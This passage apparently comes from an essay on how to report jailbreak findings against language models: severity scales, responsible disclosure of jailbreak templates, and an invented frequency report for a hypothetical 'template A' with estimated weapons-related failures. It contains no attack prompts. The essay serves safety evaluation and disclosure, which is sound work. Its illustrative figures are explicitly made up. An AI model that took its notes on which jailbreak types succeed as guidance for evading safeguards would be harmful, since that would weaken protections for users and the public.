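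The version and date need to be precise. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its refusal test change from day to day, which it cites as evidence that developers are modifying the safeguards around them. The same model can also reach users through several products. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) covers both the programming interface and the consumer website, and names them separately. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. The open-weight setup fairly simulates an attacker who downloads the model, but it is less relevant to a company that plans to add its own filters. Kaiyom and colleagues note that the UK's AI safety institute once published results for five models without even naming them.

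A severity rating belongs here too, but readers need its components as well as the total. Anthropic's draft scale has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. This rule is useful when a developer grades its own product because it removes one way to play down a finding, though reviewers can still disagree about the four scores that go into the calculation.

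Some developers will object that a report like this helps attackers. None of the fields requires the wording of a template, and MLCommons already publishes success rates by type of attack while keeping its prompts secret. But an attacker who learns that one kind of role-play works on 80% of goals still knows where to look. On Anthropic's scale, a public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, so publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe.

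It is therefore better to send the template to the developer, wait a fixed time for a fix, and then publish the form without the template. An outside auditor should also see the template, or readers will have to take the result on trust. Reporting to the developer is the weak point because, according to Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and labs don't guarantee that they will act on reports. For open-weight models, where a fix can't reach existing copies, a team might publish only the severity and the effort, leaving out even the type of template.

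### The frequency report

The team can't use its 1,000 prompts to fill in a frequency report, because none of them was a plain request. Suppose the developer samples 2,000 plain harmful requests from its logs and sends them to the model. People read the replies, most of which are short refusals, and find ten failures, or 0.5%. The developer can now fill in the frequency report. These entries are invented too.

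| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | One conversation |
| Population and period | All users of the consumer chat service in December 2026; 10 million conversations a day |
| Source of the profile | 1,000 harmful requests from November's logs: 900 plain, 90 using a weaker template, ten using template A |
| Rate per harmful request | 1.65% (95% interval about 1.1% to 2.2%) |
| Rate per million conversations | 1.65 (about 1.1 to 2.2), or 16.5 failures a day |
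| Failures a day by severity | 13 minor, 3.4 serious, 0.1 involving mass-casualty weapons |
| Judge error | Correcting for it lowers the total to about 13 a day |
| Untested demands | Other languages, tool use, long conversations, harmful requests that the log filter missed, and all 9,999,000 other conversations |
| If template A spreads | At half of harmful requests, about 40% succeed and failures reach 404 a day |
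| Later check | Due 31 January 2027, with the same judge and a fresh sample |

The developer needs both rates. The rate per harmful request measures how well the safeguards work, and it stays useful if the number of harmful requests changes. The rate per million conversations measures how common failures are across the whole service. It would fall if more people used the service for harmless tasks, such as finding recipes, even if the model stayed the same.

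The interval combines the sampling error in the logs and the tests. About 70% of the variance comes from the logs, mainly because template A appears in them only ten times, so reading more logs would narrow the interval more than running more tests. The true rate could easily lie outside the interval, which doesn't account for judge error, the untested demands, or the possibility that people use the templates differently from the testers.

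Choosing the unit to score takes some care. Oathout and colleagues score whole conversations because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. They count three partial answers that add up to a working tool as one serious failure, while scoring each reply separately might find no failures. An agent that works for hours may need a different unit, such as a task.

The table includes a row for a spreading template because the main estimate depends on what attackers are currently using. The row doesn't need a probability. A manager can still use it to decide in advance who would notice the spread and who would respond.

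Only the later check can show whether the other rows were any good. The developer should settle on a method before release and keep it, since OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after changing its procedure. OpenAI's earlier forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for the invented service would have done respectably if the service had 11 or 25 failures a day. If it had 160, something important was missing from the profile or the tests.

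Outside researchers can complete only part of a reporting form because developers hold most of the usage data. They can measure success rates for plain and templated requests, take the mix of requests from public logs such as WildChat, name that source, and leave the rate per million blank. The result will be rough, as OpenAI's forecasts from WildChat were, especially for misbehaviour involving tools. A company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model has its own logs, which are a better guide to its own risk than the developer's.

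Developers can also publish rates without publishing conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, but not for its replies to distressed users. A developer that considers exact rates too sensitive could give a range, such as one to ten per million, and let an auditor confirm it.

### Which report should carry more weight

How much weight each report deserves depends on how many failures would be tolerable. Under the 3/n bound, a developer needs about three days without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a service fails less than once a day on average. Showing that it fails less than once a decade would take about 30 years without a failure, with the same model and the same users throughout.

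Frequency should count for more than discovery when harm adds up from many small failures, such as insults, slightly wrong advice or crude scam messages. A large service will produce some of these failures however good it is, and the developer can measure their rate within days and see whether a change lowers it.

When a single success could be catastrophic, the tolerable rate is too low to demonstrate before release, so the decision should rest on the discovery report. Relevant evidence includes how much effort a breach takes, whether skilled people who adapted their attacks still failed, and whether the test suite would have detected a broken safeguard. Sampling only harmful requests makes frequency testing much faster, but it can't cover templates that people invent later.

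Cybersecurity falls in between, because the same technique may produce a harmless script or a serious attack. A reasonable first step is to ask what the output adds to the tools attackers already have. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, whatever its success rate. If it adds a little, the developer can treat it as one of many small harms and look at how often it happens. If it would speed up an expert's attack on a power grid, one reliable technique is enough to justify acting.

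The most serious objection to publishing frequencies is that a company can use a low one to excuse a dangerous vulnerability. Suppose 2% of the invented service's harmful requests concern mass-casualty weapons, whether or not they use a template. At ten uses a day, template A would then be used for one such request every five days. The template succeeded on six of the ten weapons goals, so about 0.12 of these requests would succeed each day. The company could issue a press release calling that rate, one in 83 million conversations, vanishingly rare, even though it amounts to about 44 successes a year.

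The plain requests add to the uncertainty. Of the 2,000 in the developer's sample, 40 would concern such weapons. Even if none of those 40 succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 7.5%. At 18 plain weapons requests a day, that would allow up to 1.35 more failures daily, about 11 times as many as template A causes.

Two rules would make it harder to use a low rate as an excuse. Reports should give the expected number of severe failures a year next to any rate, since 44 a year is harder to dismiss than one in 83 million. And a low frequency should never justify closing a finding in the most severe class, though it can justify waiting until next quarter to fix a rude reply. At the invented service, the developer should block template A immediately, or restrict access until it can, even though blocking the template would prevent only about half of the day's 16.5 failures.
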